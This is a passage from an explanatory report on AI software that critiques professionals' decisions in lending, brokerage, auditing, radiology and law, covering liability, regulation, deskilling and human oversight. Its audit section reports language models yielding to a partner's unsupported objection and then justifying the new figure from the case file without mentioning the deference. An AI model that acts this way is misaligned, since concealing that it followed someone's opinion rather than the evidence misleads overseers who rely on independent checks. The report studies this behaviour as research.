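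In all three studies the model gave its opinion first. None tested a critic that questions an override after the officer has decided, so the benefit of such questions is unknown. The Zhejiang results suggest that a critic could question officers who cite only figures from the file and let those who cite a fact the model never had proceed. The size of the departure from the model's opinion is a worse guide to which overrides to question, because important new information sometimes justifies a large departure.

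### Screening messages and advice for misconduct

Brokerage firms have to supervise what their staff write and recommend. AI can check a message against the firm's rules, or a recommendation against the client's recorded age, savings and tolerance for risk. When it flags a possible problem, the flag usually goes to the compliance department, so it is on record from the start. The adviser may not learn of it until someone has already formed a view.

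Messages are easy to misread. "Call me on my mobile" may be an attempt to avoid the firm's recording system or to arrange lunch. Advice is even harder to judge, because its quality depends on the client. Almazora (2026) reports in *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* that examiners from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) will look at conflicts over fees, complex products and Regulation Best Interest, which requires brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest. If a client insisted on a risky product in an unrecorded phone call, the file may look the same as if the adviser had pushed it. A critic can reasonably report that the file contains no reason for the purchase, but it can't tell who proposed it.

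FINRA, the industry regulator for US brokerage firms, says in its *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025) that its existing rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. A firm that relies on AI for supervision "may consider" the model's integrity, reliability and accuracy in its procedures. FINRA also suggests that firms log prompts and outputs, record the model version used, and have people check regularly for errors and bias.

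FINRA's member firms most commonly use generative AI to summarise documents and extract information from them. A summary can hide an error that the software missed. If software condenses 200 emails for a supervisor and leaves out the one promising a client a guaranteed return, the supervisor sees nothing in the summary to question.

There appears to be no independent published figure for how often AI screening of staff messages raises false alerts. FINRA's report discusses alerts without giving a rate. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) held an event in 2024 at which firms tested AI for detecting market abuse, and its *Composing the future* lists fewer false positives as one of the aims, not as a result. A vendor's figure from its own test set is weak evidence of how often the tool would raise false alerts on another firm's messages.

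Misconduct, like faulty consultations, is rare, so most flags will be false. If 100 of a firm's million monthly messages break the rules, a critic that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest will raise about 5,090 flags. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take more than 420 hours. Under that load, reviewers can easily fall behind or start closing flags unread. FINRA has found similar problems in how firms handle alerts about market manipulation. Firms reviewed alerts late, assigned too few trained people, or kept no record of what the reviewers concluded. Some had set thresholds too low or too high to identify meaningful activity.

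A steady flow of alerts can also mislead a firm into thinking its surveillance is complete. The FCA's *Market Watch 79* (2024) describes a firm that believed for several years that its surveillance system was receiving all its orders from one trading venue. One feed had never reached the system, but orders that arrived by another route continued to trigger alerts, which may have persuaded staff that everything worked. A firm can check for missing feeds by sending a harmless, rule-breaking message through each channel and confirming that it triggers an alert.

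It also matters who can close a flag. Linklaters' *FCA finds senior managers among those breaching communication policies* summarises an FCA review of how banks monitor staff communications. If the critic's flags about a senior manager go to that manager or to someone who reports to them, the screening will fall mainly on junior staff. Flags about senior people need to go to someone they don't control, such as a board committee.

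### An AI auditor under pressure

An audit firm might ask an AI to estimate a figure independently and compare its estimate with an auditor's. The comparison is useful only if the AI keeps to its estimate when someone disagrees without giving a reason. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) tested this by giving language models the role of a senior associate auditing a fictional manufacturer.

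Wang tested OpenAI's GPT-6, Anthropic's Claude 5.5, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen in 12 settings, each a particular model with a particular amount of reasoning. In six cases, the model estimated the reserve that a company should hold against future losses, such as customers' unpaid bills. In one case, management had recorded $850,000, while the audit team expected $1.9 million to $2.0 million. The model received each case either with management's explanation alone or with three supporting documents as well.

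The model then received one message saying that someone thought its estimate was too high or too low. The objector was the partner in charge, a fellow associate, a reviewer from another audit firm, or the client's chief financial officer (CFO). None offered evidence. In some versions, the partner hinted at a promotion or the CFO hinted at a job. Other versions contained an irrelevant remark of similar length, and a neutral message only asked the model to confirm or revise its figure. Wang analysed 9,050 replies.

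The partner's bare disagreement shifted the average estimate significantly in nine of the 12 settings, compared with the neutral message. The fellow associate and the outside reviewer each did so in seven. The CFO had much less influence. When the CFO called the estimate too high, the GPT-6 models, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet never lowered it, but Claude Haiku did in about a third of trials and Qwen in about a quarter.

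When GPT-6 and Opus changed the estimate, they almost always moved towards a larger, more cautious reserve. Sonnet, Haiku and Gemma moved in whichever direction the partner favoured. When the partner called the estimate too high, Sonnet lowered it by an average of 20% of the gap between management's figure and the audit team's, which would be $220,000 in the case above.

When a model changed its estimate, it seldom gave deference as the reason. It usually derived the new figure from the case file, citing past loss rates or untested claims, and mentioned the objector in only a minority of replies. Models that kept their estimates mostly cited the lack of new evidence. In a file containing only the final answer, a partner and an AI would therefore appear to have reached the same conclusion independently, when the AI had adopted the partner's opinion. This deference of an AI to a person is the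 reverse of the automation bias that worries regulators, and it is just as damaging to a second check.

The job and promotion hints never made the models more compliant. Compared with the irrelevant remark, a hint reduced the models' movement towards the objector by 5.8% of the gap. It raised the share of replies that escalated the matter by 41 percentage points, and the share that named a threat to independence by 59 points. Opus and all but the smallest GPT-6 model treated the CFO's hint of a job as such a threat in nearly all replies, while the smallest did so in 62%. The models treated the partner's hint of a promotion as a threat much less often, and Opus never did.

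The professional code for auditors makes a similar distinction, listing employment with a client as a threat to independence but not promotion within the firm. The models may have learned this from writing about audit ethics, in which a client who offers a job is often the wrongdoer. They also resisted the outside reviewer no more than their own colleague, so they seem to have distinguished people by whether they had a stake in the figure. However, Wang's experiment wasn't designed to show why the models responded as they did. Both hints also praised the model's work, and an earlier version of the partner's message that contained only approval had reduced compliance too. Praise could explain the smaller movement in GPT-6, Opus and Sonnet, but not why they named the threat.

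The cases had no correct answer, so the experiment measured how much the models changed their estimates, not how accurate the estimates were. Each model faced only one objection, and no human auditors took the same test. The models changed their estimates substantially when they received documents, which shows that most of them could respond to evidence, but the problem was that they also responded to opinion.

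Wang proposes telling the AI to treat an unsupported objection as a request for evidence, but nobody has tested this. An audit firm can also store the AI's first estimate where the partner can't alter it, and keep every later challenge and revision beside it. The firm should test objections that an estimate is too high as well as objections that it is too low. If partners only ask a model like GPT-6 whether a reserve is too low, the model's estimates will drift upwards, and staff will do unnecessary work on accounts that were sound.

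Audit regulators rely heavily on human review. Wang reports that the UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) issued guidance on generative AI in March 2026, asking reviewers to stay sceptical and watch for automation bias. The guidance also mentions having one AI review another, but two models that defer to each other could agree without either having checked anything. Participants in discussions held by the body that writes international auditing standards called human oversight non-negotiable. Neither the guidance nor the record of those discussions covers what the AI does when its reviewer disagrees. Under the standards of the US regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), asking management a question does not by itself produce sufficient evidence, and auditors should corroborate the answers. These rules concern the evidence for a judgement, whoever makes it, so an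 AI that changes a figure because a CFO disagreed would fall short of them, just as a person would.

### Results that come late and mix skill with luck

The physicians who rated the Nairobi visits often disagreed about whether a treatment was wrong. Profit on a loan looks like a much better reference standard because a lender can calculate it to the nearest yuan, but only after the loan ends. Chen and colleagues had to leave out loans that borrowers hadn't finished repaying. An auditor's estimate of unpaid bills can't be checked until customers pay or fail to, and bad advice may come to light only when a client complains.

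Luck also affects each result. In the Zhejiang study, the officers' changes added an average of 0.21% of the amount lent, but the standard deviation from loan to loan was 6.16%. A typical officer approved 720 loans in the year. If the loans' results were independent, the standard deviation of that officer's yearly average due to chance would be:

6.16% / √720 ≈ 0.23%

Chance variation would therefore be slightly larger than the average officer's whole contribution. An officer who added 0.21% would still appear to lose money in nearly one year out of five. The lender would need about 3,500 loans, or almost five years of work, to distinguish such an officer from one who added nothing. By then the model, the economy and perhaps the officer's job would have changed.

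A recession can turn a hundred sensible loans bad at once, or make every forecast an analyst published that year look too optimistic. A manager who counts each of these as a separate mistake will be far too confident in their verdict on the loan officer or analyst. A lender can judge officers sooner by having someone who doesn't know how the loans turned out read a sample of the cases where officers overrode the model, and check whether each override rested on information the model lacked.

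Profit also measures only how a loan turns out for the lender. When borrowers at the Zhejiang company fall behind, its collectors may contact their relatives and business associates to shame the borrowers into paying, and the company usually recovers at least the sum it lent. An officer who approves a loan that a family can barely repay may therefore seem, in the data, to have improved on the model's decision.

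## Settling who answers when the AI critic is wrong

Nobody can sue an AI critic or strike it off a professional register. When it makes a mistake, the patient or client, the professional, the employer or the developer bears the consequences. Who gets the blame depends largely on how the professional responded to what the critic flagged and on what the software recorded.

### One scan, four outcomes

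Suppose a patient reaches an emergency department with signs of a stroke. A clot-dissolving drug may prevent lasting disability if a clot is the cause, but it can be disastrous if the brain is bleeding. A radiologist reads the CT scan and reports no bleeding. An AI critic compares the report with the scan and flags a possible bleed. The radiologist can then revise the report or override the flag.

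| | Who suffers harm | Who probably gets the blame | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag right, radiologist follows it | Nobody, because the doctors withhold the drug | Nobody, though a manager may count the first report as an error | A flag and a correction |
| Flag right, radiologist overrides it | The patient, whose bleeding gets worse | The radiologist | A correct warning and its rejection, both dated before the harm |
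| Flag wrong, radiologist follows it | The patient, who misses a useful drug | Possibly nobody, because the disability looks like the result of the stroke | A flag and a final report that agree with each other |
| Flag wrong, radiologist overrides it | Nobody at first | The radiologist, if the employer counts unresolved flags | An open flag against a sound decision |

A false flag that the radiologist follows is the hardest of these mistakes to discover. Anyone reading the file later will see that the software and the radiologist both reported a bleed. The only evidence against it is the radiologist's first report, so the software must keep that report.

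An overridden false flag can also cause trouble later. Clot-dissolving drugs sometimes cause bleeding in patients whose first scan was clear. If that happened here, the log would show a warning about bleeding, an override, and then a bleed. An investigator who knew the outcome could easily mistake the false flag for a correct one, unless someone reread the original scan without knowing what followed.

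Overriding a correct AI flag creates the clearest evidence against a radiologist. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently on the stored images. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin on the likely effect in court: jurors are reluctant to excuse a trained specialist for missing an abnormality once someone has pointed it out and they can see it themselves.

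A closed US malpractice claim that did not involve AI shows how much an overlooked written warning can damage a doctor's defense. In *Bias at the Bedside*, a bulletin from the insurer ProAssurance, Hunyady describes a 57-year-old woman whose scan report listed a large aortic aneurysm as the fourth of five findings. Her doctor recorded having reviewed the report but had overlooked the aneurysm. It ruptured four days later, and the patient died. Hunyady writes that nobody could have defended the case at trial. The family also sued the radiologist who wrote the report for not telling the doctor directly. A hospital might face a similar claim if its AI critic buries a vital warning among trivial ones.

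### What mock jurors decided

An experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, tested whether an AI's correct finding makes a radiologist's error look worse. More than 1,300 members of the public judged two invented lawsuits, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed in a stroke patient. In the other, a radiologist had missed a chest abnormality, and the patient died after delayed treatment. Each participant read one of five versions, chosen at random. One version did not mention AI, and the others varied whether the AI had found the abnormality and whether participants learned its error rate.

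In the brain-bleed case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when there was no AI, and nearly 75% did when the AI had found the bleed. When the AI had missed it too, 50% sided with the patient, but only a third did if they also learned how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong. Bernstein says that people who know the AI makes mistakes are also more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it.

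*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a later experiment by the same group, with 282 participants. It used the brain-bleed case again, and the AI's finding was always correct. Of the participants told that the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's finding, 106 of 142 (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) of those told that the radiologist had read it first alone and then again with the AI's finding.

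This result is encouraging because an AI critic comes after the professional's own decision. But the experiment changed both the number of readings and the independence of the first reading together. A radiologist who dismisses the AI's flag without looking at the scan again may not be treated as leniently. Participants in both experiments also decided after reading a short account, whereas a real jury hears opposing experts and deliberates.

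In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues studied cases in which the AI advised first. Their participants were 1,202 US laypeople, 1,358 German laypeople and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while US courts leave the judgment to lay juries. Everyone read about a cancer patient who came to harm after chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

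Tacconelli and colleagues compare accepting advice with rejecting it. Arranging their averages by the dose the patient received shows what the AI's disagreement cost the doctor:

| Who rated the doctor | Dose given | AI agreed | AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US laypeople | Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| US laypeople | Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German physicians | Standard | 6.03 | 5.79 |
| German physicians | Non-standard | 6.07 | 5.31 |
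| German laypeople | Standard | 5.24 | 4.94 |
| German laypeople | Non-standard | 4.80 | 4.73 |

Every rating of the doctor's reasonableness was lower when the AI had disagreed, although two of the six differences, the German physicians' for the standard dose and the German laypeople's for the non-standard one, could easily be due to chance. US laypeople thought a doctor who gave the standard dose was less reasonable if the AI had recommended something else, even though the treatment and the harm were the same. To that extent, the AI's opinion had become part of the standard for judging the doctor.

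The pressure has limits, since all three groups rated accepting and rejecting the AI's advice about equally when it recommended the non-standard dose. A flag that cites an established guideline is therefore riskier to override than one that proposes something unusual. The new US results replicate those of the original experiment, which Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) ran with 2,000 US adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*

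None of these experiments tested a doctor who made a sound decision and then reversed it because of a false flag. The closest evidence is that doctors who accepted the AI's advice and whose patients still came to harm received ratings as good as or better than doctors who rejected it.

Some people also blame the AI, which can't pay anyone. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 US participants to divide the fault for accidents such as a voice-cloning scam between the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed it and the AI. Up to 36% gave the AI some of the fault. The researchers then asked again without the AI as an option. In 27% to 73% of the cases where a participant had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation, some of its share moved to the victim or the user. None of the accidents involved an AI critic, but a clinician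 who works with one is exposed to a similar shift in blame. The researchers relate their finding to Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest the machine absorbs too much of the responsibility.

### When obeying is safer than being right

Suppose the radiologist thinks the flag has a probability p of being right, and that a wrong decision in either direction would harm the patient equally. The patient is better off if the radiologist overrides whenever p is below 50%. But a radiologist who also fears blame will consider two other chances: b₁, the chance of blame after overriding a right flag, and b₂, the chance of blame after following a wrong one. For self-protection, overriding is better only if:

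p × b₁ < (1 − p) × b₂, which means p < b₂ / (b₁ + b₂)

If b₁ is 75%, as in the mock-juror experiments, and b₂ is 25%, an invented figure, the threshold is 25%. A self-protective radiologist will then obey any flag with a 25% to 50% chance of being right, even though overriding it would be better for the patient. In the earlier example of a critic reviewing 400 consultations, 32% of its flags were right, so a radiologist with no better information would obey all of them. Reading the scan before seeing the flag lowers b₁ to about 53%, which raises the threshold to 32%.

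Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology experiments, describes the radiologist's position in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Baird adds that patients then face anxiety and unnecessary follow-up tests.

### Professional, employer and developer

A patient who sues for negligence in the US or Germany generally has to show that the doctor owed them a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the harm. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* describes the usual standard for a breach as the skill and care that a reasonably competent practitioner in the same specialty would have shown in similar circumstances. Neither following nor overriding a flag is negligent in itself. The radiologist who followed the false flag could still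 be liable if a competent colleague would have seen that the scan was clear.

According to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, most legal experts still hold the professional responsible for a decision made with AI assistance. China's top court likewise holds judges responsible for such decisions. The article adds that once a tool is accurate and widespread, ignoring it could become negligent. Court rulings offer little guidance so far. Tacconelli and colleagues say there are too few negligence cases involving medical AI to study, and Penn State notes that most malpractice claims settle privately or take years.

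*Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* separates the liability of the professional, the institution that buys and installs the AI, and the developer. An employer is usually liable for its staff's negligence at work, and it can also be negligent itself. A hospital contributed to the wrongly revised report if it never measured its critic's false flags, gave radiologists 20 seconds to answer each flag, or let managers rank them by unresolved alerts.

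The rules for dividing damages matter as much as the division of fault. Suppose a jury awards the patient $100,000 and puts 60% of the fault on the radiologist, 30% on the hospital and 10% on the developer. Under proportionate liability, each pays only its own share, so the patient loses $10,000 if the developer is bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full sum from any one of them, most likely the hospital. Nguyen and colleagues favour this rule for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. It would protect patients, but an uninsured clinician with a small share of the fault could have to pay the full award.

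Hospitals and developers can also agree by contract which of them pays. Clinicians are rarely party to that contract. Before buying a critic, a hospital should therefore state in writing that it will defend staff who considered a flag carefully, whether or not they followed it.

In the EU, a person harmed by a defective product can claim against its manufacturer without proving negligence. The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An AI critic sold before then comes under the 1985 directive, and lawyers dispute how far it applies to software. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* also mentions a proposed law on fault-based claims involving AI, but the European Commission has since withdrawn the proposal.

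A single false flag won't prove that a critic is defective, since every critic raises some. The claimant would need evidence such as a false-flag rate far above the one the developer advertised. The new directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so a radiologist who only lost a promotion because of a false flag could not claim compensation under it.

### What the AI Act requires, and from when

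The AI Act puts its main duties on high-risk systems, which include those meant to monitor and evaluate workers. The examples in the European Commission's *Employment* guidance suggest that whether a critic is high-risk under this category can depend on who sees its flags. The category excludes software that spots a misrouted parcel and tells only the employee in charge, but includes a law firm's system that scores associates and uses the scores to assign clients. A private flag to a radiologist resembles the parcel alert, while a ranking of radiologists resembles the law firm's scores.

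The high-risk list also includes AI that helps a court interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. A European court that installed software like Jiangsu's, which compares a judge's sentence with a prediction, would probably be using a high-risk system even if only the judge saw the warning. A clinical critic can be high-risk without being on the list if it counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment.

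The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk duties. The dates are now:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Employers support their staff's understanding of AI | 2 February 2025 |
| Right to an explanation | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for AI that evaluates workers or assists courts | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
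| High-risk duties for older systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Outside the public sector, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules covering it take effect is exempt until its design changes significantly. In 2027, a private hospital group could therefore install an AI critic that ranks its staff and avoid these rules for years.

Once the duties apply, employers will have to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work (provision reproduced by Mishcon de Reya). The people who oversee the system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stay aware of automation bias (European Commission, *Article 14*). *EU AI Act human oversight* counts it as a failure if an override needs a superior's approval or leaves no record.

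These provisions don't fit an AI critic well. The employer chooses the overseers, so it could choose a manager and leave the radiologist with no legal power to override anything. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also criticise how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for automation bias between providers and deployers. The Act gives overseers the power to override the AI but doesn't protect them from being sued if they do.

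### Automated decisions and explanations

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect a person. This restriction would apply if a hospital's system automatically suspended radiologists after ten unresolved flags. An employer might try to avoid it by having a manager sign each suspension. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, however, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. A professional could argue the same about a score that managers almost always follow.

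The AI Act's right to an explanation reaches further because it also covers decisions in which a person takes part, as agentliability-eu's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out. According to Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), someone whom a decision significantly harms can ask for an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 covers systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as evaluating workers, but not systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. A radiologist demoted over the AI's flags might therefore have a right to an explanation even if the stroke patient does not.

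Even the radiologist's right to an explanation is uncertain for now. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the amendments kept the general starting date of 2 August 2026, and the right takes effect on that date. But the rules defining a high-risk system don't apply to staff evaluation until December 2027, so an employer could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain.

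Ordinary data protection rights may be more useful in the meantime. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's script are the candidate's personal data. An AI's comments on a named radiologist's report look very similar. If the comparison holds, the radiologist can ask to see them and have factual mistakes corrected, subject to limits that protect patients and other people.

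### A fair hearing for the accused professional

A false flag can harm the professional's career as well as the patient. The professional may have to defend a decision made months earlier using a record that leaves out the reason for it. In another of Hunyady's cases, a man with severe back pain had recently been constipated. He told the emergency doctor that his bowels had moved, and pushed the doctor's hand away from his abdomen. The doctor noticed urinary incontinence and suspected pressure on the spinal cord, but the man died of a ruptured colon. Expert witnesses faulted the doctor for considering only the spine, and Hunyady suggests anchoring as a cause. Everyone who reached these conclusions knew how the patient had died. The doctor may have been careless, but the file isn't enough to establish whether anchoring was the cause.

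An employer that wants to use a flag against somebody needs a procedure that can find the flag wrong:

1. It tells the professional promptly which decision the AI flagged, and who has seen the flag.
2. It gives them the flag, the record and instructions the AI worked from, the version of the software, and the measured false-flag rate for that kind of objection.
3. A specialist from another department or hospital judges the original decision before seeing the AI's verdict or the outcome.
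4. The professional can add what the record left out, and the reviewer answers these points in writing.
5. If the review supports the professional, the employer marks the flag as false, removes it from any totals, informs everyone who received it, and reports the error to the developer.

A reviewer who receives only flagged cases will know that the AI objected to each one, so the employer should mix in unflagged cases. If a flag suggests patients are in immediate danger, a second radiologist can check the accused radiologist's work until the review is complete, without this counting as discipline.

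One reviewer may not be enough. In the example of the 400 consultations, the critic raised 56 flags, of which 18 were right and 38 false. Suppose a reviewer recognises 80% of real faults but also finds fault with 20% of sound decisions. The reviewer would uphold about 14 of the right flags and eight of the false ones, so about a third of the upheld flags would still be wrong. If two such reviewers had to agree, and their errors were independent, they would uphold about 12 right flags and one or two false ones. Reviewing every flag twice would be expensive, but an employer needs the second review only when it intends to punish someone.

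When the EU's AI Office investigates an AI provider for a suspected breach of the AI Act, the provider has the right to defend itself and to see the file, apart from confidential material. A professional should have at least the same rights when that provider's software flags their reasoning as faulty.

### Whether courts should see overrides

If patients' lawyers can obtain every override, professionals have a reason to obey flags they think are wrong, and to write defensive explanations, or none, when they do override. This makes it harder for the hospital to learn why they reject certain flags. Many US states protect hospital peer review from malpractice suits on similar grounds, so that doctors will discuss one another's mistakes openly. Excluding overrides from evidence would also spare the radiologist from jurors who assume the AI is usually right.

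The strongest objection to keeping the log secret is that it may be an injured patient's only proof that a clinician dismissed a clear warning without reading it, or that the hospital had known for months that its AI critic was unreliable. Secrecy could also hurt professionals by hiding their careful explanation for an override or their employer's pressure to comply. And it would be one-sided if doctors could still tell the jury when the AI had agreed with them.

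Peer-review protection doesn't normally cover the patient's own medical record, which suggests a workable way to decide which evidence can be used in a claim. A flag raised while the radiologist was treating the patient belongs in that record, along with the radiologist's response. Flags from later audits, staff rankings and pooled override rates could stay out of claims against individual clinicians, but patients who sue the hospital over the critic should be able to obtain the pooled rates.

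Courts can also reduce the unfair weight of a flag without hiding it. An expert witness could assess the radiologist's report before learning what the AI found. Jurors could hear how many flags the radiologist received that day and what share of such flags are false. In the stroke case, the jurors know the flag was right, but the radiologist had to decide without knowing that. If nine in ten of the critic's earlier warnings about bleeding had been false, overriding this one after a second look at the scan may have been reasonable.

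## Keeping people able to check the AI that checks them

A radiologist who overrides a warning about bleeding has a good defence only if somebody has established how often such warnings are false. That requires people who can read scans well without the critic's help and will say when it is wrong. But the critic also grades these people and affects what they look for and write down, and their hospital may come to treat its verdicts as the right answers. The hospital could end up testing the critic against radiologists who learned from it what a good report looks like, in which case both would pass even if they made the same mistakes.

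The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an older version of this problem in 1983. Engineers install an automatic control system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it works. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, in a passage quoted in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's institutions. An AI critic makes the task harder because, unlike those control systems, it keeps a record of the operator's mistakes.

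### Whether people can oversee an algorithm

Many laws assume people can catch an algorithm's errors. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies on human oversight and compares them with the research on how people use algorithms. Most of that research suggests people can't oversee algorithms reliably. Police in London believed a facial recognition system's matches about three times as often as the matches were correct. US judges often departed from an algorithm's advice, usually for the worse, for example by detaining defendants it had recommended for release. Green concludes that requiring human oversight creates a false sense of security and shifts the blame for a bad algorithm onto frontline staff.

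Green's evidence mostly concerns algorithms that predict risk. It includes an exception in which staff using a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the tool's errors. About a tenth of the bail judges that Angelova and colleagues studied also did better than the algorithm. Some people can therefore oversee an algorithm, and an organisation has to find out whether its own staff can. Green would require government agencies to show evidence of this before they adopt an algorithm, and then to win public approval. A private hospital has no such public approval process, but it could still refuse to buy a critic until a trial shows that its staff can recognise false flags.

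Staff who recognise an error may still not act on it. The EDPS describes an algorithm that sorted Polish job seekers into three categories between 2014 and 2019. Advisers could formally override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The EDPS adds that people may hesitate to override a system because it could later prove right.

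Outsiders have difficulty telling when people have stopped disagreeing with an AI. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. Like any simple agreement rate, this doesn't show whether officers rejected the right recommendations. Some regulators treat very frequent agreement as a sign that the decision is effectively automatic. But a quota of overrides would be a poor remedy, since staff could meet it by rejecting good advice. Somebody has to examine a sample of the cases where the person and the AI agreed.

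### Whether professionals lose skill

*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, argues that better AI can weaken oversight. Doing the work keeps people able to judge it, and they do less of it as the AI improves. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts may become worse at noticing what a contract leaves out.

The main evidence for such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors called endoscopists look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen, and then switched it on or off according to the date of the examination. In the three months before the software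 arrived, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months after, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 examinations they did with the software off (22.4%). The plausible range for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

With the software on, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of another 734 examinations. This was no better than their own rate before the software was introduced, but about three percentage points higher than their unassisted rate in the same months. Comparing only the two groups from those months would therefore make the software appear to improve detection. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some randomised trials exaggerate the benefit of AI because exposure to it has weakened the unassisted performance used for comparison.

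However, the fall may have had another cause. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795, mainly because Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which let them take more patients from the waiting list. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre UK that the extra workload might explain the result (republished by Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. In their published reply to critics, Budzyń and colleagues say they designed the study to generate hypotheses rather than settle the question.

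A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the AI was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed. The odds ratio was 0.93, with a plausible range of 0.76 to 1.12. This range excludes the Polish estimate of 0.69 but overlaps with that estimate's own range (0.53 to 0.89). The seven less experienced endoscopists improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the AI, but after adjustment for differences between patients, they showed no clear gain or loss once it was removed.

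The two studies can both be right. The Polish endoscopists alternated between days with AI and days without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade after people stop using the AI. This is only partly reassuring, because a hospital that relies on its staff to check an AI will have it running most of the time, which puts the staff in a similar position to the Polish endoscopists.

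Other evidence is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, even report that endoscopists who had trained with AI later performed better, though they studied only six. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes a US survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI, but this doesn't show whether the worry is justified.

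Polyp software also marks the screen while the doctor is still looking. An AI critic comments only after the professional has decided, so it should leave professionals more practice in using their own judgment. It may even teach them, as the falling number of initial alerts at Penda suggests. But people may try less hard when they expect something to catch their mistakes. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment on mammograms in which readers became worse at detecting cancer when they expected AI support. A clinician might check a dose less carefully because they expect a red alert if it is wrong. No published study appears to have measured this effect over months of work with an AI critic.

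### AI that checks the people who train AI

AI developers face the same circular problem. They train language models partly on human ratings. People grade or compare a model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Developers also treat human ratings as the correct answers when they test a model. Raters get tired and overlook things, so developers and researchers have begun to show them an AI's opinion or check their work against it.

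In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people labeled excerpts from community conversations by theme, such as vaccine hesitancy. Those who saw labels suggested by a language model worked no faster than the others, but they felt more confident and adopted many of the suggestions. When the researchers used the resulting labels as the answer key, the model's score rose significantly, although its answers had not changed. The themes were a matter of interpretation, so many of the adopted labels may have been defensible, but the higher score is still weak evidence of the model's accuracy because its suggestions had influenced the answer key.

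Researchers sometimes show people a model's answers before those people have given their own. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two people checked emotion labels that a model had already filled in for 40 pieces of text, and agreed with the model 70% to 80% of the time. The researchers then tried a blind round, without the model's labels, but went back to showing them for the next 160 pieces.

*WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a better order for annotating what a remark implies about its speaker. Annotators answer before they see the model's output, and an expert reviews the cases where the two differ. The model's output revealed inferences that annotators had missed, such as that someone who complains that a dish doesn't look vegetarian is probably a vegetarian. But an expert who reads only the disagreements will miss any error that the annotator and the model share.

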